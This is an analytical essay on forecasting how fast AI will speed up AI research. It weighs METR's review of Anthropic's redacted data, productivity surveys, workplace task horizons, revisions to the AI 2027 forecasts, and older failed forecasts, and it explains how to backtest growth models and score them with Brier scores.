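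METR said its estimate may be too low if some growth rates have risen further in recent months, if AI takes over more research tasks, or if AECI has understated gains in practical usefulness, as it sometimes seems to have done. METR also said the estimate may be too high if it gave too little weight to causes other than AI, if progress is slower on tasks that are hard to verify, or if Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually low.

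Readers can't judge most of these possibilities. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, but it acknowledged that the public must rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He said in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and that competitors could learn from them how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

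METR said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so it could strengthen METR's conclusion or cast doubt on it. A forecaster should therefore treat the conclusion as the opinion of well-informed outsiders, not as a reproducible measurement. It deserves some extra weight because METR found it surprising.

An earlier episode shows why outside access helps. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic judged that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the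 AI systems of mid-July was low, but concluded that those systems had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A growth model would give almost the same forecast for 1.97 as for 2, but a reader of the public statement could easily have entered a much lower number.

### Personal productivity and company progress

Anthropic's employees reported far larger gains than the benchmark scores show. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal AI system said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by as much.

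METR had already found in a 2025 trial that such reports can be badly wrong. It randomly chose which tasks experienced open-source developers could do with AI. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them 19 per cent slower. They used the AI systems of early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about present systems. Their error in judging their own speed is more likely to persist, because it depends more on people than on the AI systems.

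METR then ran a follow-up with newer AI and reported in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that AI now probably speeds developers up, but that selection made the trial an unreliable guide to how much. Developers who depend on AI may refuse to join a trial that makes them do some tasks without it, or may withhold the tasks on which it helps most. The trial then measures the effect only on the remaining tasks and underestimates how much AI helps. This problem is likely to grow as AI improves, which would make experiments less reliable at the time forecasters most need them.

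Surveys avoid that problem but reintroduce the errors of self-assessment. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, the median reported uplift was 1.4 to 2 times, but METR saw reasons to doubt that the gain was so large. An Anthropic survey from earlier in the year covered only 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) criticised that survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and thought it provided little evidence about the overall risk.

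Overconfidence alone can't explain the gap between a 12-fold gain in personal productivity and a twofold gain for the company. Developers in the 2025 trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5, and correcting for that would still leave an 8-fold gain. The rest of the gap may arise because discovery speeds up less than employees do. Growth models describe this with two parameters from the debate over diminishing returns. The first, $\lambda$, is below 1 because researchers get in one another's way, so the rate of discovery rises less than proportionally with research effort. The second, the elasticity of substitution $\sigma$, measures how easily labour can replace computing power, since research needs both. The table assumes $\lambda = 0.5$, equal weights on labour and computing power, and no change in computing power.

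| Gain in every researcher's productivity | Rate of discovery if $\sigma = 2$ | Rate of discovery if $\sigma = 1$ | Rate of discovery if $\sigma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 times | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 6 times | 1.7 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 12 times | 2.2 times | 1.9 times | 1.4 times |

Every entry in the last row falls within METR's range of 1.3 to 3. The reports of Anthropic's staff could therefore be roughly correct, even though the company was only about twice as fast. But they could also be far too high, because with a larger $\lambda$ a much smaller gain in productivity would produce the same result. At $\lambda = 1$ and $\sigma = 1$, for example, a gain of 3.6 times makes discovery 1.9 times as fast. A modeller who accepts the figure of 12 and leaves out these two effects would make the feedback loop far too strong.

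People can also save a lot of time on work that wasn't worth much. Someone who would never have spent a day on a chart may have an AI agent make it in two minutes. By one measure the agent saved a day of labour, but the chart is worth only what the person would have given up to have it. Amy Deng of METR therefore looked for an upper bound on productivity gains when she estimated them from 5,305 coding-agent transcripts.

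The same doubt applies to the volume of code. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR argued that, on standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone more than doubled the output of an individual researcher. Suppose that coding and other work combine in the same way as labour and computing power do when $\sigma$ is 1, and that coding has a weight of one third. Eight times as much code then gives

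$$8^{1/3} = 2$$

times as much research. With a weight of one half, it gives 2.8 times as much.

Kwa assumed that a line of code is as valuable as it was before 2025, and he noted that others at METR disagreed with his conclusion. In a reply to Kwa, one reader described a workplace where AI lets people test more product ideas in code, but they find good ones about as often as before. Another reader considered a researcher who spends half their time coding and the other half on work that code cannot replace. Even if coding took no time, that researcher could only double their useful code, so an eightfold rise would mean that people were writing a lot of code they didn't need.

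### Workplace tasks

Naam criticises benchmarks more broadly, using data on how AI performs in everyday use at AI companies. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI agents' monthly success rates on internal tasks of different lengths from January to July, and it updated the series in November. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period. By Naam's calculation, the 80 per cent time horizon, the length of task on which AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time, was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from ECI scores put it at about 9 hours for OpenAI and 6 hours for Google, which is 33 and 41 times as high. The original *AI 2027* forecast was more than 100 times too high.

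Part of this gap may arise because METR times generally skilled programmers, while an expert who knows a particular field or codebase can be as much as ten times faster. A task that takes METR's testers five hours might take an expert at OpenAI half an hour. Naam acknowledges that METR and *AI 2027* recognized this difference. A tenfold difference would reduce the 33-fold gap to about threefold.

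The 80 per cent standard is also very sensitive to requests that nobody could fulfil. Suppose that 15 per cent of the requests at a company fail because they are ambiguous or a tool is broken. To succeed 80 per cent of the time overall, an AI system must succeed at 94 per cent of the rest. On the curve for early 2026, its 80 per cent horizon drops from 90 minutes to about 11, although the system is just as capable. Naam raised OpenAI's reported figure to allow for such failures. He says the uncertainty in this adjustment doesn't change his main conclusions much, but the example shows that they depend heavily on getting the adjustment about right.

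But ambiguous requests and broken tools are part of real research. A forecaster should remove them from the data when estimating what AI could do under good conditions, but keep them when estimating how fast a company will progress, unless the company is likely to fix them.

A constant gap between workplace and benchmark horizons would only delay the dates in a forecast. If workplace horizons were 33 times shorter but grew at the same rate, they would reach any given level five doublings later, or 20 months with a doubling time of four months. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied.

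If that continued, an equation that uses benchmark scores would increasingly overstate the feedback. But four months is a short period, and researchers choose which tasks to give AI. As AI systems improve, people tend to trust them with longer and vaguer tasks, so the success rate can stay level while capability rises. The success rate can also overstate AI's capability if people hold back tasks they expect it to fail. OpenAI would have to give old and new systems the same sample of workplace tasks to separate these effects from a real slowdown.

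### Whole research projects

Benchmarks and workplace logs do not show whether AI can carry out a whole research project. One test would be to give AI agents the questions behind several unpublished papers and ask the researchers who wrote the papers to judge the results. Because the papers are unpublished, the agents could not have learned the answers in training.

An automatic test can check whether code runs, but an expert has to judge whether the work answers the question well enough to publish. If the agents' code usually worked but the judges rejected most of the research, a growth model would need at least two numbers for capability, one for engineering and one for research judgement. Authors may prefer their own way of answering a question, so other experts should judge the work too.

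### What fits together and what doesn't

AI systems that often fail can still save a lot of time if people can cheaply check their work. Suppose a researcher has a task that would take four hours by hand, and an AI agent succeeds at such tasks 60 per cent of the time. It takes ten minutes to give the instructions and 20 minutes to check the result. If the researcher does the task by hand whenever the agent fails, the expected time is

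$$0.5 + 0.4 \times 4 = 2.1 \text{ hours}$$

which is almost twice as fast as working alone. An agent like this would have an 80 per cent horizon far below four hours, and it could not run a research project by itself.

The findings at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can therefore all be true. METR learned that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people and makes few fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw some signs that these would soon matter more. Naam's data are evidence against forecasts that AI will soon do research without people, but they don't show that AI has no effect on the pace of research. A growth model that assumes complete automation needs evidence about autonomous work, which METR's twofold figure doesn't provide.

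The trends are harder to reconcile, because Anthropic's scores on well-specified tasks rose faster than before while OpenAI's agents improved slowly on workplace tasks. Anthropic may have sped up more than OpenAI, or benchmark scores may be rising without a matching improvement at work. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing success rates on its own workplace tasks. Naam complains that Anthropic has released nothing as detailed as OpenAI's data.

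Researchers also disagree about what caused Anthropic's acceleration. METR attributes most of it to AI. According to Naam, the economists Imas and Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Imas and Garicano leave open how much came from AI. The two accounts may overlap because companies pay to run AI agents. If Anthropic spends ten times as much on agents that help with research, an economist can count the money as a larger input, and METR can count the agents' work as AI's contribution.

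The acceleration could continue without growth in that spending only if each new AI system did more research for the same money. An outsider would need figures on both agent spending and algorithmic efficiency to check this. METR saw such figures, but the public version of its report doesn't include enough of them.

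## How earlier model-based forecasts have fared

Most events that growth models of AI forecast have not happened yet, so nobody can score the forecasts on their final dates. Forecasters can still check the models' intermediate predictions, such as those about the efficiency of algorithms or AI's effect on research. These checks should separate errors of date, speed and structure, because a model with the right equation but too low a growth rate will give a date that is too late, while one with the wrong equation may match the data for decades before failing completely.

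### Infinite population in 2026

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot made the best-known forecast of the second kind in the journal *Science* in 1960. They calculated that human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Their equation was

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = a_0 N^{1+1/k}$$

where $N$ is the number of people and $a_0$ and $k$ are constants. This is the basic growth equation with an exponent of $1 + 1/k$, and its solution is

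$$N(t) = \frac{K}{(t_0 - t)^{k}}$$

The authors fitted this curve to 24 estimates of world population from the previous two thousand years. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) reports that they found $K$ = 179 billion, $k$ = 0.99 and a singularity at $t_0$ = 2026.87. The exponent is therefore about 2, and each doubling takes about half the time left before the singularity. The curve typically differed from the population estimates by only about 7 per cent. The authors claimed that Napoleon, with the figures available in his day, could have predicted the date to within 30 years.

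They had reason to expect such a curve because people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may develop better technology and support still more people, whereas crowding slows the growth of most species. ConservationBytes' *Global human population pushing Earth past breaking point* (2026) reports that before the 1950s, growth sped up as the population rose. But the pattern may be more recent than von Foerster thought. The physicist Victor Yakovenko finds that population grew exponentially at first and followed the hyperbola only from about 1700, a change he attributes to industrialisation and fossil fuels.

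The next table compares the equation with rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Population from the equation, billions | Actual population, billions | Growth from the equation, per cent a year | Actual growth, per cent a year (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 1993 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
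| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 | 72 | 0.9 |

The growth rate peaked in the 1960s, but the population had started far enough above the curve to stay there until about 1993. A list kept by Umpleby includes a 1987 *Science* item called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the equation did better in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections. By 1980 the growth rate had fallen below the equation's, but anyone who checked only population size would have thought the equation was working well. Even with data up to 2000, people could still fit a hyperbola. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) describes an analysis that tried singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050 and found a plausible exponent for each.

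The equation failed because birth rates fell. Better technology no longer led to larger families, which broke the loop in which people improved technology and technology increased the population. The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, thinks von Foerster's mathematics was sound but that he mistook a temporary pattern for a universal law. The 1960 paper's margin of 5.5 years either side of the date covered only errors in the equation's constants.

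Von Foerster probably didn't expect the population to become infinite in 2026. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he was using the equation to draw attention to population growth, and the date he chose was his own 115th birthday. The paper also said its forecast depended on population growing as it had for two thousand years. The paper was wrong to expect that growth to continue unless a deliberate policy limited births.

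*1960* (Alexander, 2019) connects this failure to AI. If technology advances faster because there are more people to invent things, slower population growth removes the source of the acceleration. AI could restore it by letting companies spend money to create more researchers. The population record therefore doesn't show that an AI feedback loop must fail, but it is a reason to check each link in the loop separately, including whether companies keep spending their gains on more research.

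### Biological anchors

The most influential AI forecast of the early 2020s went wrong for a different reason. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an effect at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. She based this on estimates of how much computation the training would need and how fast the available computation was growing. Her growth model did not include any feedback from AI to research.

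For the first part, she used comparisons with biology, including the computing capacity of a human brain and all the computation in animal brains throughout evolution. These comparisons, which she weighted and combined, gave the forecast its name, "biological anchors". For the second part, she projected companies' spending, the price of computing power and the efficiency of algorithms. Together these determine "effective compute", which the AI Futures Model also uses.

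Cotra's median forecast for the arrival of transformative AI was about 2050. In 2022, she moved it to about 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, with a 15 per cent chance by 2030 and a 60 per cent chance by 2050.

In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviewed Cotra's forecast. Its writer, Scott Alexander, also helped write *AI 2027*, so he has a stake in how people judge such forecasts. He draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the forecast's assumptions with later estimates from Epoch AI. Cotra was fairly close on spending and the price of computing power, but she expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the later estimate was 3 times. Overall, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had forecast.

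Suppose that training the AI system takes a trillion times as much effective compute as was available at the start. At steady rates, the wait is

$$\frac{12}{\log_{10} 3.6} \approx 22 \text{ years} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{12}{\log_{10} 10.7} \approx 12 \text{ years}$$

If Cotra had corrected only her estimate of algorithmic efficiency, growth would have been 8.3-fold a year and the wait about 13 years. Her median was later than this calculation implies because she expected spending to grow more slowly after an initial jump. The biological comparisons seem strange, but they had little effect on the forecast. Alexander reports that the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result.

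Cotra took her figure for algorithmic progress mainly from OpenAI's study of image recognition, whose 16-month doubling time amounts to about 1.7-fold a year. She lowered that figure because researchers can improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on a broad goal. Later research found much faster progress on hard tasks, where many improvements remain to be found, than on easy ones like the task in that study. Cotra had warned that she spent the least time on this part of the forecast.

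Crox also put Epoch AI's numbers into a 2023 version of Tom Davidson's growth model, in which AI can speed up research. This moved the median date for AGI from 2043 to 2030. Alexander takes this as evidence that the method was good and one or two inputs were bad. That seems right about how fast effective compute grows, which people have now measured. It is less certain about the date, because AGI has not arrived and we can only say that 2030 agrees with what many forecasters now believe.

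A reader of Astral Codex Ten offered another explanation, that social pressure may have largely fixed the answer beforehand. If Cotra had used a higher figure for algorithms, she might have adjusted something else to keep a reasonable-sounding date. The reader didn't claim to know which explanation was true or accuse her of deception. There is no way to test this now, but a forecaster can reduce the problem by choosing inputs before seeing the date they produce.

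### Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and other critics

Yudkowsky criticized the forecasting method itself in 2021. He thought the amount of computation in a brain is a poor guide to how much an AI system needs, because AI developers don't use the brain's methods. He expected a new approach to make the calculation irrelevant, arguing that if existing methods wouldn't succeed until the 2050s, people would probably find better ones first.

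Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that he used the forecast mainly to put rough bounds on the date, not to pinpoint it. Used that way, the forecast could support the claim that transformative AI was likely this century even if AI developers followed a completely different path from the one it assumed.

The evidence partly supports both sides. Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was probably too late, though an earlier date would still be consistent with 2050 as a rough upper bound. His main reason, that a new approach would appear, looks weaker. According to Alexander, no such approach has appeared, and progress has mostly followed the trends people were already measuring. Alexander counts one change relevant to Cotra's period, when AI systems began to spend more computation on answering each question and time horizons started to rise faster, but he doesn't think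 it was the sort of break Yudkowsky meant.

Two less famous criticisms were more precise about the problem. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate calculation depended mainly on one or two assumptions. He thought the most important was that computers would keep getting cheaper, but he also pointed out how little work had gone into the estimate of algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argued that the forecast was overconfident because Cotra had used single values for several growth rates instead of ranges. Her model gave less than a 10 per cent chance of a date as early as 2030, and a wide range for algorithmic progress would have raised that probability.

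### The AI 2027 forecasts and their revisions

The AI Futures Project's forecasts are harder to grade because the group has changed both its growth model and its milestones. Its April 2025 milestone was a superhuman coder, which must be fast and cheap as well as skilled. An automated coder is an AI system so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) could also replace the best human researchers. A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

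| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo); superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | about the end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

Consecutive rows forecast different milestones, except for December 2025 and April 2026 and for August and November 2026, so only those two pairs show how much the group changed its mind. Lifland did keep a consistent series for AI at about the TED-AI level, with a median of 2032 in December 2024, 2031 in April 2025 and 2033 in July 2025.

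The AI 2027 scenario was faster than its authors' median forecasts from the start. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said that Kokotajlo's median had already moved from 2027 to 2028, and that readers might treat the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) then moved the group's calculated dates for full coding automation three to five years later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the group compared its scenario with events and found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a rate at which two years of the scenario would take about three.

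Second Thoughts points out that the average of 65 per cent came mainly from benchmark scores and the construction of data centres. Revenue reached 80 per cent of the prediction, but uplift, the extent to which AI speeds up research, reached only 17 per cent. The scenario had therefore predicted the inputs to AI research much better than the feedback that would lead to an explosion. Discussing the grades, the AI Futures Project explained that its estimate of uplift for early 2025 had been too high because METR had not yet published the trial in which AI slowed developers down. The group thought this had perhaps made the prediction's grade unfairly low.

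After the grading came out, one of the scenario's authors reported that AI companies' revenue had passed the prediction. In March 2026 a reader posted a higher overall estimate of 70 per cent, but it came from ChatGPT, so it deserves little weight.

By April the group was again moving its forecast dates earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons. METR had improved its time-horizon measurements, and new AI systems had continued the faster trend seen since 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the 80 per cent time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years of work to one.

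A rough calculation shows that the shorter doubling time brought the forecast forward more than the lower horizon requirement did. METR put the leading 80 per cent horizon at about an hour and a half, which is about 12 doublings away from a three-year horizon. If each doubling takes 4 months instead of 5.5, they finish 18 months sooner. Lowering the requirement to one year removes another 1.6 doublings, or about six months. The doubling time is based on a measured trend, though the group had to judge how fast the trend now was.

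In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Nobody knows how long a horizon an AI would need to count as an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times as fast engineers work with AI, by projecting doublings of the gain above 1. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5, and three doublings raise uplift to 2, then 3, then 5. The change of method made their forecast dates only slightly earlier.

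### The surprise of November 2026

The largest revision came three months later, after METR's study of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's twofold figure that progress is now about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speedup of at least 1.7 times in November. All the authors now expect a SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give TED-AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028.

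This time the forecast was too slow, though the size of the error depends on METR's estimate. METR's range for the total acceleration runs from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI still caused 80 per cent of the increase, its contribution would be about 1.2 at the low end and 2.1 at the high end. The August forecast would look much more accurate if the contribution were 1.2.

The group tried several ways of predicting when a SAR would arrive.

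| Method | Predicted arrival of a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extrapolate AI's research taste (its skill at choosing experiments) at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate the labour uplift that employees report | mid-2028 |
| Extrapolate the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extrapolate the rise in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

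The last method, the only one that uses the full growth model, gives the earliest date. It is also the most vulnerable to errors in the model's structure, because it assumes that the equations are right and the usual inputs were wrong. With Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than one run in 25 passes the filter, and those that pass combine inputs in ways he had not considered likely. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, the predicted date became later. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in both the inputs and the equations, but they described their analysis as highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion about which were wrong.

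Zvi agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of a SAR in 2027 at a little under 50 per cent. He also criticized forecasters for waiting to update until METR confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting about their own progress.

The data on workplace tasks suggest the opposite error, since Naam found that the original scenario's task lengths were more than 100 times too long. A factor of 100 is almost seven doublings, or more than two years of progress at one doubling every four months. So in the same month, events were five months ahead of *AI 2027* on AI's contribution to the pace of research and more than two years behind it on autonomous work. The scenario assumed these would rise together. If AI can speed up research this much while still failing at most long tasks, that assumption was a structural error, which readers can't detect from a single grade for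 the scenario's pace.

### Forecasts without a growth model

Model-based forecasts can be compared with those from panels of forecasters, most of whom rely on judgement instead of equations. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and for "superforecasters", people with excellent records on questions about politics and economics. It asked when AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters gave about a 2 per cent chance that this would happen by 2025, and the AI experts about 9 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that score in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave an average probability of about 10 per cent to the results that occurred, and the experts gave about 25 per cent.

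On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, the median date for the first general AI system also moved much closer, from several decades away in 2021 to the early 2030s by 2023. The tests a system must pass to qualify include assembling a model car and being taken for a human in a long conversation, so the date is not comparable with one for a SAR or for transformative AI.

The panels therefore expected too little progress, much as Cotra did, even though they didn't use a growth model. The superforecasters' skill at other subjects didn't help them much here. Readers could at least trace Cotra's error to one number, whereas when a panel's median moves by decades, its members may each have had different reasons.

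But the comparison doesn't show that growth models are more accurate. Forecasters in the tournament predicted benchmark results a few years ahead, while Cotra forecast an event decades away. Some Metaculus users had presumably read her report, so the site's predictions are not a clean test of how well people forecast without models.

### Shared errors

Forecasters who follow AI closely also tend to err in the same direction. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research moved his forecast to later dates, partly because progress that year had not been unusually fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo also moved their forecasts to later dates that year. Zvi later reported that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so METR's estimate was well above both his range and Kokotajlo's.

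The forecasters read the same benchmark results and one another's work. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the people who forecast catastrophic risks from AI as a small, closely connected group. Two of the most prominent voices in November, Cotra and Paul Christiano, are married to each other. METR's heavily redacted report was the most influential new evidence behind the latest warnings.

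The effect on the value of agreement can be large. If $n$ forecasters have equally uncertain estimates and every pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$, their average is as informative as that of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. The November update has six authors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, they count as 1.2 independent forecasters. Nobody has measured the true correlation, but a group that builds one growth model together and reacts to one report probably has a high one.

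There are too few separate cases to derive a standard correction, such as moving every forecast two years earlier. Von Foerster's forecast was too fast. Since 2020, AI forecasters have more often underestimated change, as with algorithmic progress, mathematics and the acceleration at Anthropic. The main exceptions are the *AI 2027* predictions about uplift in 2025 and about long tasks at work. These exceptions matter because they concern whether AI can do research without people, which most forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend on.

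Early assessments of a forecast can also reverse. Six months after *AI 2027* came out, FutureSearch (2025) cited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's doubts about coding agents to support its own later dates. A year later, METR's findings favoured the earlier dates. People can soon check the prediction of a SAR in 2027, but only if AI companies keep going at full speed. If they pause, a year without a SAR would not test the forecast.

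## How to test a growth model and weight its forecast

A forecaster can test a growth model long before its predicted date arrives. The easiest test is to change one assumption and run the model again, which requires no data.

### Replace each critical assumption

The forecaster lists the critical assumptions, replaces each one with a plausible alternative and records the effect on the conclusion. The table shows the results for the basic growth equation with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.4$. In every row, growth starts at 100 per cent a year and the stock of chips is fixed. The elasticity of substitution $\sigma$ again measures how easily labour can replace computing power, and the two have equal weights.

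| Change to the growth model | Does progress keep accelerating? | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| None (research depends only on AI labour) | Yes | 5 |
| Research parallelises badly ($\lambda = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.08$) | Yes | 6.5 |
| AI improves only once every six months | Yes | 5.2 |
| Research also needs computing power, with $\sigma = 1$ | No | 12 |
| Research also needs computing power, with $\sigma = 0.5$ | No | 27 |
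| Better software makes experiments cheaper | Yes | 5 |
| $\sigma = 0.5$, and better software makes experiments cheaper | Yes | 5 |

The last two rows show why changing assumptions one at a time isn't enough. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. Adding this effect to the original model changes nothing, because computing power doesn't limit research there. But if research needs computing power, the same effect turns a slowdown back into an acceleration, because each doubling of efficiency doubles both AI labour and the number of experiments. Whitfill and Wu assume instead that useful experiments grow in size along with the largest AI systems, so better algorithms don't increase the number of experiments.

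Testing a growth model requires changing its equation as well as its numbers. When Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$, checks such as leaving out 2024, when AI may already have been contributing to research, made little difference to their conclusions. The answer reversed only when they changed the equation to count large experiments instead of raw computing power.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give another example. They estimate that software efficiency has been growing at a continuous rate of 1.1 a year, OpenAI's computing power at 1.3 and its staff at 0.85. With two thirds of the weight on computing power, the returns to research are

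$$\frac{1.1}{\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1.3 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.85} \approx 0.96$$

which is very close to the threshold of 1. If $\sigma$ is 1 and computing power stays fixed, only labour's third of the weight counts, and the figure drops to 0.32.

This test shows which assumptions need evidence. It can't show which of them are true, and it misses any assumption the forecaster hasn't noticed.

### Backtest against a simple trend

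In a backtest, the forecaster fits the model to data up to some past date and compares its predictions with what happened next. The forecaster should also backtest a simple trend, because a complicated model's extra detail is justified only if the model predicts better than the trend.

For example, the leading time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate was about 15 minutes in February 2025 and about 90 minutes a year later. The table shows what three rules would have predicted.

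| Rule | Predicted horizon after a year | Error, in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months | 49 minutes | 0.9 too low |
| Doubles every 4.5 months | 95 minutes | 0.1 too high |
| First doubling takes 4.5 months, each later one 10 per cent less | 115 minutes | 0.4 too high |

The steady 4.5-month trend had the smallest error, but all three errors are small compared with the uncertainty in METR's measurements, which can span more than three doublings for a single AI system. METR also changed its methods during the year. This backtest is therefore very weak evidence on whether doublings are getting shorter.

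Backtesting a model from several past dates gives more comparisons and shows whether it did well only in one unusual period. Forecasters should use the data available at the time and choose the equation before looking at the results. They can't fully forget what happened, though, so a good backtest is weaker evidence than an equally good prediction made in advance.

The data contain no intelligence explosion, so backtests also cover only parts of a growth model, such as the growth of algorithmic efficiency. Ho and Whitfill point out that Jones's equation was meant for a whole economy, where the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. Full automation could multiply research labour by orders of magnitude within a few years. If the increase is sudden enough, the equation implies almost instant progress, even though researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish.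 A model can also fail after a long run of success, as von Foerster's population equation did after passing its tests for about two decades.

### Score predictions on which models differ

Forecasters can also write down near-term predictions and score them later. The most useful predictions are those on which rival models disagree.

One candidate is the length of tasks that AI completes at work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, says that influential forecasts have AI doing tasks that take people years by 2027, while the horizon in OpenAI's internal data has grown much more slowly. Suppose the question is whether OpenAI's 80 per cent workplace horizon will at least double in the next six months. At one doubling every four months it would grow 2.8-fold, so a forecaster who trusts the benchmark trend might say 85 per cent. One who trusts the workplace data might say 25 per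 cent. (Both figures are illustrations.)

The usual way to score such predictions is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

$$\text{score} = (p - o)^2$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability, and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25. If the horizon fails to double, the first forecaster gets 0.72 and the second gets 0.06. If it does double, they get 0.02 and 0.56.

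The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is $q$ but reports $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

which is lowest when $p$ equals $q$. A rule that used the plain distance between $p$ and $o$ would reward exaggeration. Someone who believed 70 per cent would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying so, but only 0.30 for claiming to be certain.

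The result of a single question is weak evidence for or against a model, because unlikely events sometimes happen. If one model gives each event a probability of 60 per cent, another gives 50 per cent and the first is right, it takes nearly 400 independent questions for the difference in average score to reach twice its standard error. If the models give 25 and 85 per cent and the first is right, it takes about eight.

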